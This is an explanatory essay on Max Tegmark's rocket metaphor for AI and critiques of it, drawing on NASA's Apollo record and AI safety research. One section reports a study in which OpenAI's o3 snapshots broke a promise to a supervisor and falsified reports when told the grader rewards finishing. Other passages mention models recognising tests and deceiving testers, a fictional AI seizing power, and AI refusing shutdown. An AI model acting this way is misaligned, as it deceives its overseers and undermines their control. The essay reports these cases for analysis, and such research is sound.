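# Max Tegmark's rocket metaphor for AI: power, steering and destination

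## The three-part metaphor and where it came from

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to a rocket, which needs engines strong enough to leave the ground, a means of steering, and somewhere to go. He argues that AI likewise needs *power*, *steering* and a *destination*. Power is what the systems can do. Steering is the means of making AI go where people intend, through the design of the machines and rules for their use. The destination is the kind of future society that people want from AI. Tegmark presented the three parts together in *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, a talk he gave at the TED conference in April 2018.

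Tegmark introduced the rocket metaphor with Apollo 11, his example of what people can do when they use technology wisely. He described AI as an even more inspiring journey, powered by something stronger than rocket engines and carrying all of humanity rather than three astronauts. He then turned to power, describing how fast AI was improving and where the improvement might end. On steering, he argued that people should work out beforehand what could go wrong, as NASA did. On destination, he went through several futures, including a superintelligence under human control and one that replaces humanity, and complained that almost nobody discusses which to aim for. He closed with a choice between drifting "like a rudderless ship" towards obsolescence and steering on purpose.

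Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that he and others founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards good uses and away from large-scale harm. He credited the rocket metaphor to his friend and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn was an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, as the podcast host Steve Hsu notes, and he also gives money to organisations that work on catastrophic risk.

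### Tallinn's two-stage rocket

The metaphor goes back at least to January 2015, and its early form had two parts. That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Tallinn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk as speakers in a 4 January session on whether an "intelligence explosion" is science or fiction. In a script that appears to be for this talk, since it names Tegmark as the conference's host, Tallinn ended by proposing a "rocket metaphor" for AI development. He argued that developers should first maximise acceleration, but that steering should gradually become their main concern if they want to avoid catastrophe.

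The conference kept reporters out, but the line reached the press within weeks. When Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quoted Tallinn from a press release as saying that building advanced AI "is like launching a rocket". He said the first challenge was acceleration, and steering needed attention once the rocket picked up speed.

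Recommending acceleration first is surprising for a safety campaigner, and it fits poorly with an argument earlier in Tallinn's own script. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he imagined a self-driving car whose only instruction is to get from A to B as quickly as possible. Its passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters behind them. Adding the speed limit as a rule hardly improves the ride, because the car still accelerates and brakes as violently as it can. A system that optimises hard will tend to push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. Tallinn concluded that capability and constraint have to grow "in concert", which is different from developing one after the other.

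The word "gradually" partly reconciles the two. A weak system with the wrong goal does little damage, so the need for steering grows with the strength of the engine, and it may make sense to work mostly on power at first. That leaves open when to switch, and a developer who enjoys working on the engine can always put it off.

Tallinn also thought steering would be hard because AI development is a "distributed global effort" with nobody in charge. Steering it requires coordination, but each company or country has local reasons to press on, even where all of them would do better if all held back. He recommended Scott Siskind's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses a child-eating monster to represent that kind of trap. The comparison with a moon shot is weak on this point because Apollo had one agency in charge. Tallinn raised the problem three years before Tegmark added Apollo to the metaphor.

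Tallinn hardly mentioned the destination in 2015. He described what would happen if the AI rocket missed its target, a silent, dead universe in place of everything anyone had cared about, but he didn't describe the target. Tegmark nonetheless credited him in 2018 with all three parts, as something Tallinn "likes to point out", so Tallinn may well have added the destination himself in between. He kept speaking about AI in public, and Starmus (2017) billed him to speak on the subject at that year's science festival.

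### Power and wisdom in *Life 3.0*

Eight months before the talk, Tegmark published *Life 3.0* (2017), a book on the same questions. It has material for all three parts of the metaphor: a chapter on the intelligence explosion (power), a discussion of how to align a machine's goals with people's (steering), and a chapter of twelve possible futures that ends with a section called "What Do You Want?" (destination). But the book is not organized around the rocket, which no chapter or section heading mentions, and its title comes from a different scheme. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, cannot learn during its lifetime. Life 2.0, meaning people, can learn and so rewrite its own software. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could also redesign its hardware.

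In 2017 Tegmark usually framed the issue in two parts, power and wisdom. Days before the book came out, he said in an MIT discussion, Wilson and Tegmark's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that he was optimistic as long as people win the race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which they manage it. He used nearly the same sentence in an essay for NPR that MIT News excerpts, and at TED he called this the *wisdom race*.

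The idea of a destination was already in that MIT session. When students come to Tegmark for career advice, he asks where they want to be in ten years. He would be annoyed if a student answered only with misfortunes to avoid, such as cancer, unemployment and being stabbed, because he thinks that is no way to plan a life. Yet he said society plans for its future this way, since nearly all films about the future are dystopias and he saw few serious attempts to describe a future worth having. He also mentioned rockets in the session. While discussing the responsibility of scientists, he recalled Tom Lehrer's song about Wernher von Braun, who built V-2s for Hitler and then rockets for the United States. In the song, von Braun says that where the rockets come down is not his department.

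It seems fair to read the 2018 version as the two-term race with "wisdom" divided into two parts. Steering is knowing how to make AI do what people intend, and destination is knowing what to intend. A society could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a company could solve the whole technical problem and still use AI to bring about a future that people had never agreed to.

### What Tegmark means by power

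Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He uses the same definition in *Life 3.0*, according to the reading notes on sive.rs. He keeps it broad to cover both brains and machines and to avoid what he calls "carbon-chauvinism", the idea that only things made of meat can be smart.

The definition doesn't specify which goals, and the rest of the metaphor depends on that omission. If intelligence included having the right goals, a rocket with a big enough engine would steer itself. Since it doesn't, Tegmark treats *value alignment* as a separate task, which means making a machine understand people's goals, adopt them and retain them. He gives the example of the West African black rhino, which humans drove to extinction without hating it, because they were smarter and had other goals. He expects the danger from advanced AI to arise the same way, from machines that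 are competent at pursuing the wrong goals. The definition implies only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, not that very capable machines will have bad ones.

To show how AI's power grows, Tegmark asks his audience to picture a landscape of tasks. The height of each spot represents how hard it is for AI to do that task at human level, and the sea level, which is rising, represents what AI can do today. He advises people to avoid careers at the waterfront. If the water ever covers everything, machines will have reached *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which means matching human intelligence at all tasks. Anyone who says there will always be jobs that people do better than machines is therefore predicting that AGI will never come. People might still choose to keep some jobs for themselves, for the income or the sense of purpose.

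His examples in 2018 were robots that do backflips, rockets that fly themselves, software that generates fake faces, and AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero became the world's best player of the board game Go by playing against itself, without using some 3,000 years of human experience at the game. Tegmark was less struck that it beat human players than that it outdid the AI researchers who had spent decades handcrafting software to play chess and Go.

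Go and chess have fixed rules and a clear winner, but most tasks in the landscape do not. Height in the landscape represents how hard a task is for AI, which may not match how hard it is for people. Walking is easy for people, for example, but by Tegmark's account robots had only recently managed it. People are therefore poor judges of a task's height, which makes the advice to move inland hard to follow.

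### From AGI to superintelligence

In Tegmark's account of power, the rocket becomes dangerous at the last step, when AI begins to improve itself. If machines can do every task, they can do AI research, and AI will then drive most of the progress in AI. That progress could be faster than human research and development, which takes years. Systems that repeatedly improve themselves might quickly leave human intelligence far behind and become *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at everything. Tegmark called this intelligence explosion a controversial possibility and did not predict it outright.

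The argument is much older than the talk. In *Life 3.0* Tegmark quotes the British mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument therefore already included what Tegmark calls steering.

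The book opens with a story that follows Good's logic hour by hour. A secretive company team switches on an AI, Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once, by two in the afternoon version 5.0 is running, and by nightfall the team puts version 10.0 to work earning money. At this point Prometheus still lags well behind people in many areas, including social skills. The explosion can therefore begin once the sea covers one hill, the programming of AI, although the order of the talk might suggest that the sea must cover the whole landscape first.

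In 2018, Tegmark contrasted two well-known researchers' views on when AGI would arrive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it was hundreds of years away, while Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was trying to get there much sooner. Tegmark said surveys showed that most AI researchers were closer to Hassabis and expected AGI within decades. Eight years later, AGI in Tegmark's strict sense, which covers all tasks, has not arrived, but the "within decades" prediction could still prove correct. The estimate of hundreds of years has become very hard to defend. Tegmark's own timeline also seems to have shortened. Three years ago, TED's summary of his *How to keep AI under control* (2023) described superintelligence as likely to arrive "within a few years".

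### Andrew Ng's engine and fuel

Like Tallinn, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, explained AI with a rocket in 2015. In an interview by Caleb Garling, which appears in Ciencia en Canoa's *Why ‘Deep Learning’ Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* (2015), the engine is the deep learning model, a program that learns from examples, and the fuel is data. A rocket with a large engine and too little fuel will not reach orbit, and one with a tiny engine and a ton of fuel will not lift off. In a September interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world just yet*, Ng instead made large computers the engine. He added that the supply of data had outgrown what machines could absorb, and that the machines were now catching up.

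Ng's account of power is better than the one Tegmark gave at TED. Tegmark compared AI's growing power to a rising sea but didn't explain what raises it. Ng did, and he also explained why a bigger engine is no use without more fuel, or more fuel without a bigger engine. AlphaZero complicates his account because it generated its own training data by playing against itself, which means that a big enough engine can sometimes do without data from people.

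Ng's rocket has no steering and no destination beyond "interesting places", so it can fail only by falling short. He left out steering deliberately. He told Harris that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples to match an input to an output, such as an email to the label "spam" or "not spam". Such a system doesn't move toward anything on its own, so there is nothing to steer. He thought the fear of superintelligence had probably just peaked, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

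Andrew Ng told Garling, in the interview on Ciencia en Canoa, that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Both problems might come in hundreds of years, but nobody had yet set foot on the planet, and he did not see how anyone could "productively worry" about it now. His timeline, like Brooks's, has not held up, but his doubt that early work can be productive has lasted better. Someone can accept that AGI is close and still doubt that engineers can design the steering for an engine nobody has built.

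## Steering: can it be planned before the power arrives?

Tegmark thinks engineers have to work on steering early, however hard that is, because a serious mistake with AGI might leave nobody able to correct it. In his TED talk he called this *safety engineering*, which means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system and designing it to prevent that. But he used "steering" for at least three different jobs, and safety engineering suits one of them much better than the others.

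One part of steering is making AI robust and secure. Tegmark asked the audience to raise a hand if their computer had ever crashed, and many did. He argued that people can't hand decisions and infrastructure to machines this "buggy and hackable". Another part is value alignment, as in his black rhino example, which involved no bug. A machine with the wrong goal can run flawlessly, and making it more robust only makes it better at pursuing that goal. A third part is society's wisdom in managing technology. Tegmark credited biologists and chemists with winning bans on biological and chemical weapons, and he wanted AI researchers to win a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Society would also need this wisdom to deal with a robust AI perfectly aligned with a dictator, which raises the question of whose goals a machine should have.

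Tegmark moves between these jobs without saying so. His model of good planning is NASA, which had to put people on top of explosive fuel tanks. But the danger he describes shortly afterwards is a machine with the wrong goals. Rocket parts don't have goals, and they don't behave better when someone is inspecting them. So even if NASA's planning had worked perfectly, it would mostly be evidence about robustness.

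### The case against learning from mistakes

Tegmark's main argument for planning ahead has four steps:

1. Some technologies can fail so badly that people cannot recover.
2. AGI is one of them.
3. People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, so learning from mistakes is a poor strategy for AGI.
4. Planning can do the job instead, as NASA's planning for Apollo 11 shows.

Tegmark contrasts AGI with fire and cars. People "screwed up a bunch of times" with each, and then invented the fire extinguisher, the traffic light, the seat belt and the airbag. He considers AGI, like nuclear weapons, too powerful for people to learn from mistakes in this way.

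It's hard to deny that some failures are final, and all-out nuclear war might be one. But people have also learned a lot from smaller nuclear mistakes, such as accidents and false alarms. AGI could presumably fail in both ways, but a final failure would depend on something like the intelligence explosion, or at least on systems that people can no longer switch off. Anyone who expects AI to stay correctable at every stage can reject the argument at the second step.

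Tegmark's argument also has a gap before its last step, because if trial and error is hopeless, planning might be hopeless too. The sensible conclusion would then be to leave AGI unbuilt. Tegmark therefore needs evidence that planning works, and he cites the Apollo program.

### What NASA learned from its mistakes

Tegmark said that NASA "systematically thought through everything that could go wrong" before Apollo 11 and that this ensured the mission's success. NASA did plan obsessively, but two and a half years before the landing it lost three astronauts on the ground to a hazard it already knew about.

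On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were sealed in their capsule for a simulated countdown. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure, and a fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc. The Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's original designation, found in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that internal pressure had held the inner hatch shut and that NASA had no procedures for such an emergency. No fire or medical teams were standing by, because nobody had classified the test as hazardous.

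NASA had considered the risk of fire. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and officials believed they had removed every source of ignition. That was the only explanation a Senate committee heard, according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, an excerpt from the committee's report. *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk* (Jones, 2019) recounts that Joseph Shea, who ran the spacecraft programme, told colleagues a few months before the fire that there would be no fire without a spark unless the astronauts "bring cigarettes aboard". NASA had also tested the flammability of the cabin materials in pure oxygen, but at 5 pounds per square inch rather than at the pressure of the ground test, according to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*. The Senate committee blamed overconfidence after years of success with pure oxygen. This is a worrying case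 for Tegmark, because NASA had thought about what could go wrong and ruled it out.

NASA's forecasts could also be too pessimistic. A formal risk analysis put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back at "less than 5 percent", Jones writes, and NASA cancelled the work because its administrator feared the numbers would harm the programme. NASA later attempted seven landings and succeeded at six. The analysis was probably too pessimistic about individual components. But Jones also thinks that awareness of the risk drove the enormous effort to reduce it, so a pessimistic forecast may have made success more likely.

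After the fire, NASA built up to the landing one flight at a time. George Low, who took over from Shea, describes the sequence in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, a chapter in a collection NASA published in 1971. The anomaly counts below are his and cover only the spacecraft.

| Flight | What was new | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 4 | First Saturn V rocket, no crew | Almost perfect |
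| Apollo 5 | Lunar module, no crew | Worked well |
| Apollo 6 | Repeat of the Saturn V flight, no crew | Major failures in the rocket's propulsion and the spacecraft adapter |
| Apollo 7 | First crew, in Earth orbit | 22 anomalies |
| Apollo 8 | Crew in lunar orbit | 8 anomalies |
| Apollo 9 | Both spacecraft together, with crew | 26 anomalies |
| Apollo 10 | Rehearsal at the Moon without landing | 38 anomalies |
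| Apollo 11 | Landing | 22 anomalies |

Apollo 6 is the most instructive of these because its failures came from defects that had not shown up on Apollo 4. A planner who trusted that one excellent flight would have put people on a faulty rocket. On the ground, about 5 percent of components that were otherwise ready to install failed a vibration test, and 10.3 percent failed a thermal test. Low considered testing the most important factor in the spacecraft's reliability, and thought that without these two tests NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first landing.

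Planning deserves some of the credit. Because flight controllers had rehearsed failures for many hours, they could tell the crew to ignore the computer alarms that sounded during Apollo 11's descent. Low thought a less prepared team might have aborted.

Even then, NASA couldn't foresee everything. In 1970 an oxygen tank ruptured on Apollo 13. Engineers had designed the thermostat switches on its heater for 28 volts, but a changed procedure let the ground crew run them at 65. The switches fused shut before launch, the heat damaged the insulation on a wire, and the wire short-circuited in flight. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) classes both Apollo 1 and Apollo 13 as unpredicted problems, unlike the later shuttle disasters, whose warning signs NASA had seen and ignored.

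So NASA still learned from mistakes, but it planned where to make them. Tegmark has a good reply, which is that this is what safety engineering means. NASA had its rocket failures with no crew aboard and its component failures in a test chamber. The programme recovered even from the fire, which killed three men. On this reading, Tegmark's slogan was too strong, but his advice to get the mistakes over with while they're still small is sound.

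But this requires early tests to be informative about the final flight. Apollo 10 was close to Apollo 11 in almost every respect except the landing. NASA deliberately reused procedures from flight to flight and assumed, as Low puts it, that any change "will void all previous test and flight experience". By that standard, a new AI model has almost no test history. Developers run many tests on weaker models before they build stronger ones, but the most dangerous failures may need abilities that the weaker models lack, such as recognising a test. A weak model that never tries to deceive its testers may be honest or just bad at deception.

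### Jet engines and cannonballs

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that it was too early to design controls for superhuman AI because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the attempt to someone in 1925, before the turbojet existed, urgently trying to make long-haul passenger jets safe. He pointed out that jets became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement.

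LeCun's argument is Andrew Ng's objection with a better example. He is right that much of what makes a jet safe depends on details of the jet. But the refinement he describes included many crashes, and aviation could learn from them because each killed at most a few hundred people. The comparison therefore helps only someone who already believes that AGI won't cause failures we couldn't recover from. The house-cat part is also out of date. In 2026 engineers have very capable systems to study, so "wait until there is an engine" now supports working on the steering.

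Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws the opposite lesson from rocketry in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). The dialogue is set in a world that has powerful rockets but no Newtonian physics. People there assume that a rocket will reach the Moon if it is pointed at the Moon and the pilot corrects for wind. A small group of mathematicians is trying to work out how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth forever, ignoring air resistance. Their critic finds this absurdly remote from real rockets. They answer that anyone who can't solve the cannonball problem is too confused about motion to aim at the Moon, and that building bigger engines won't fix that.

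Yudkowsky is right that people don't learn where to point a rocket by giving it more thrust. But in his parable he assumes there is a theory of aiming that doesn't depend on the engine. Newton's laws, which date from 1687, are such a theory, and they work for cannonballs as well as rockets. Nobody has found the equivalent for AI, and there may not be one, because what an AI system aims at may depend on exactly how its developers trained it. MIRI spent years looking for such foundations. In January 2024 it announced that it was prioritizing policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

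### When more power changes the steering

Both comparisons treat the engine and the steering as separate. In Apollo they were very nearly separate, because NASA worked to keep them apart. Only about 100 wires connected the Saturn V to the spacecraft, so one person could understand the whole connection. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have needed a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people.

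A large language model has no such boundary between power and steering. The same billions of numbers determine both what it can do and what it tends to aim at, so training that improves its abilities can also change its aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this happened.

Researchers studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The run was meant to increase capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewarded. Normally nobody can tell, because a good grader rewards what the developers intended.

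To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

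The late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The effect of the grader's described preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the late snapshot sided with the grader more than the early one did. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, which makes it less likely that the late snapshot had just become better at absorbing documents.

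A grader's preferences can influence a model's answer even when nobody has trained the model to hold a belief about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers' summary for OpenAI's blog, describes a case in which a user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data nearby indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

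The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and the results were mixed. Safety training might also have changed the outcome. Training for power can therefore shift what a model aims at, but nobody has shown that it must. The finding still bears on whether early test results hold later in training. A tester who had only the early snapshot would have seen a modest effect and could easily have underestimated the late one.

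### When more power helps with steering

More capable AI can also do some of the steering. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one processor, then tried to beat their score on several public benchmarks. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it noticeably damaged the model's general ability.

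The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

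A smaller experiment is closer to Tegmark's problem of preparing the steering for an engine stronger than the present one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's score on a safety audit to 65 percent. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

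These results are encouraging for faults that someone can already measure, but without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after days of work and would take many long runs to study. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor machines notice, so that developers wrongly believe they have succeeded. NASA had a roughly similar false confidence about fire safety at the start of 1967.

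The o3 findings strengthen this worry. A model that optimizes for whatever its grader rewards can score well on a safety benchmark for the wrong reason, and the automated researchers improve models by raising benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues also checked their methods with open-ended audits, which is better than trusting the benchmarks alone. But they didn't test whether the gains last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that changed o3.

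### Proof instead of trial and error

Tegmark's own technical answer is to stop relying on tests where safety matters most. He explained it with another rocket in early 2021, in his second interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Engineers trust a rocket to reach the International Space Station because they understand Newton's laws, he said. They don't fire it a bit to the left, miss, and try a bit to the right. He wants the same depth of understanding for any AI that affects people's lives, and for safety-critical systems he wants proof that they will always do what people expect. He gave two examples of people trusting automation that they understood less well than they thought: Boeing's 737 Max and Knight Capital, a trading firm whose new software lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes.

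It is hard to prove things about neural networks, because even someone who can read every number inside one usually can't tell how it works. Tegmark proposed using them as a first step. His group's program AI Feynman trains a network to predict data, then probes the network for simplifying patterns until it can write an ordinary formula. It recovered all 100 equations that the group took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

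Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their plan relies on the fact that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could write a program along with a proof that the program meets certain safety requirements, and a simple checker that people understand could verify the proof. Hardware could block any program that lacked one. The plan is attractive because more power makes it easier to carry out, and a superintelligence couldn't get around a correct proof.

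In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which adds that a safety proof needs a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of harm. The same year Tegmark's group reported that it could automatically turn small networks into readable code for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. AI has also become very good at finding formal proofs, which once looked like the main obstacle. But nobody has turned a large language model into a program people can read, or proved that such a model will behave as intended.

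The hardest part may be saying what to prove, because a proof covers only the conditions someone wrote down. An engineer could have correctly proved that Apollo 13's thermostat switches would open on overheating at 28 volts, but the proof wouldn't have applied at 65 volts. For limited requirements, such as software free of a known kind of security hole, people can write the conditions down, and proof could make AI much more robust. No one knows how to do that for "understand our goals, adopt them and retain them". The rocket example has the same limit. In January 1967 NASA could use Newton's laws to calculate a path to the Moon, but that calculation didn't cover the wiring, where the Apollo 1 fire started.

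## Destination: who decides where AI should take us?

Tegmark treats the destination separately from steering, since even perfect control over AI would leave open where to take it. In *Life 3.0*, he writes that if aliens with vastly better technology were approaching Earth, people could only wonder what would happen. He thinks people should instead ask what they want to happen with AI, because they are the ones building it.

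### What FLI's poll found

Tegmark told the TED audience that FLI had recently put this question to the public. Without giving percentages, he said that most people wanted superintelligence. Respondents agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who should be in charge, and some wanted only machines to be. They did not agree at all about the role of humans.

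The online poll accompanied *Life 3.0* and was open to anyone. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) covers the first 14,866 people who took it. FLI asked them whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the book's twelve futures they preferred. FLI recruited respondents through its website and the book.

The 14,866 people who answered FLI's poll chose to take part, so the poll can't show that "most people" want superintelligence. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but adding more volunteers doesn't correct for self-selection. Many respondents presumably already liked the sort of book that has a chapter on settling the cosmos, which would help explain their enthusiasm for the idea. The poll can still show that some people hold certain views, including the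 view that machines should rule alone.

Polls with better samples suggest less enthusiasm. GovAI's *Appendix B* explains that researchers at Oxford weighted their results to represent US adults. MacSurfer reports that the largest group, 29 percent, neither supported nor opposed developing smarter AI. In a national US poll that FLI released in 2025, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result in the other direction, because people can want regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing a race.

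### The twelve futures

In chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes twelve ways a future with AI could turn out. The word "upload" below means a person whose mind runs on a computer.

| Future | Is there a superintelligence? | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and AIs coexist because all respect property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
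| Egalitarian utopia | No | People abolish property and everyone has a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible |
| Protector god | Yes | An AI helps people in secret, so that they still feel in control |
| Enslaved god | Yes, confined | Its human controllers use it for good or ill |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI gets rid of humanity |
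| Descendants | Yes | AI replaces humans, who see it as their worthy heir |
| Zookeeper | Yes | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state bans the research |
| Reversion | No | People return to pre-industrial life |
| Self-destruction | No | Humanity kills itself by other means first |

FLI gave survey readers a similar list, Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), which describes each future in one sentence. Descriptions this short can mislead by leaving out important details. The one on the benevolent dictator mentions strict rules that most people like, but not the bracelet everyone wears in the book, which can sedate or execute them. Tegmark's friends and colleagues, who presumably knew more about each future, reached no consensus. People who liked a future usually also disliked something about it.

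### The argument for friendly AI

In his TED talk, Tegmark rejected three options and recommended a fourth, "friendly AI", a term he took from Yudkowsky. Such an AI isn't enslaved, but it treats people well because its values match theirs.

Tegmark objected to the enslaved god because absolute power would corrupt its controllers, enslaving a superior mind might be wrong, and the AI might break out. Each of these worries also applies to friendly AI. Whoever chooses its values before it is switched on has enormous power, if only briefly. If its makers get the values wrong, a friendly AI is as dangerous as an enslaved one that has escaped. Tegmark suggests in the book that an enslaved AI might be happy to serve because its makers programmed it to like serving. It's hard to see a large moral difference between this and friendly AI, whose makers also decide what it will want.

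One advantage of friendly AI is that it could refuse a tyrant's orders, but the same ability would let it refuse good orders, such as one to shut down because its makers have found a mistake.

Some of Tegmark's colleagues would accept human extinction if AI turned out to be a worthy descendant. Tegmark asked how anyone would know that the AIs had humanity's best values, or were conscious at all. In the book he imagines adorable robot children who pretend to share human values until the last humans die happy, and then start turning everything into paper clips. A supposedly friendly AI would be just as hard to verify, although people would still be alive to notice that something had gone wrong. He also objected that people who don't want humanity to go extinct should have a say. This seems right, but by the same reasoning people who don't want AGI should have a say in whether anyone builds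 it.

Tegmark dismissed staying with today's technology as "suicide from a cosmic perspective", because an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually destroy humanity. He's right on a long enough timescale, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes, and about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years from unaligned AI. Both estimates are rough, but unless they are wildly wrong, asteroids are no reason to hurry. Protection from asteroids also doesn't obviously depend on AGI, since NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

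Tegmark argues more convincingly in the book that a country that gives up a transformative technology loses to countries that don't, as China lost to Britain in the First Opium War. He concludes that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology broadly. He may be right about technology in general, but banning a single technology is easier, and at TED he praised the bans on biological and chemical weapons. AGI would be much harder to ban than those weapons, though, because it promises far more profit.

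Even if all three rejections succeed, most of the twelve futures remain options. For instance, Tegmark did not address the gatekeeper, which could keep people in charge of an egalitarian utopia indefinitely. He could have objected to it because it would permanently limit technological progress and might trap humanity in the solar system. Building one would also require solving value alignment, at least for one narrow goal.

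In Tegmark's book, friendly AI covers destinations as different as the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator, the protector god and the zookeeper. People could get the zookeeper even by trying to build something friendly. In that scenario, its makers tell it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, so it shuts them in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and drugs. "An AI that shares our values" mostly describes good steering, and people still have to work out which values those are.

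### Who are "we"?

President Kennedy publicly set Apollo's goal in 1961, and Congress paid for it. Apollo's astronauts volunteered, but Tegmark's AI rocket carries all of humanity, most of whom did not ask to board. Rival companies and governments are building it without an agreed goal. Tallinn's worry that nobody is in charge applies at least as much to the destination as to the steering.

In a review of *Life 3.0* for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about machine learning, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". He also notes that wealthy industrialists are prominent in the AI safety movement, which he thinks did not grow organically out of engineers' concerns. The book's opening story supports him more than Tegmark may have intended. The company that owns Prometheus manipulates elections and ends up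 running a world state, so a handful of employees choose the destination for everyone.

Impett's complaint is a little unfair, since Tegmark does discuss inequality and ownership. At TED he said "shame on us" if AI makes the economic pie much bigger and people still can't divide it so that everyone gains. The book also lists ways that the controllers of an "enslaved god" could fail at governing, from power grabs to botched successions. But Tegmark presents the futures as options for people to choose from, and whoever owns the most capable systems could make that choice before anyone else has a say.

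It also isn't obvious who should do the ordering. MacSurfer reports that in the Oxford poll, 50 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49 percent in the US military and 44 percent in technology companies, which is hardly a mandate for any of them.

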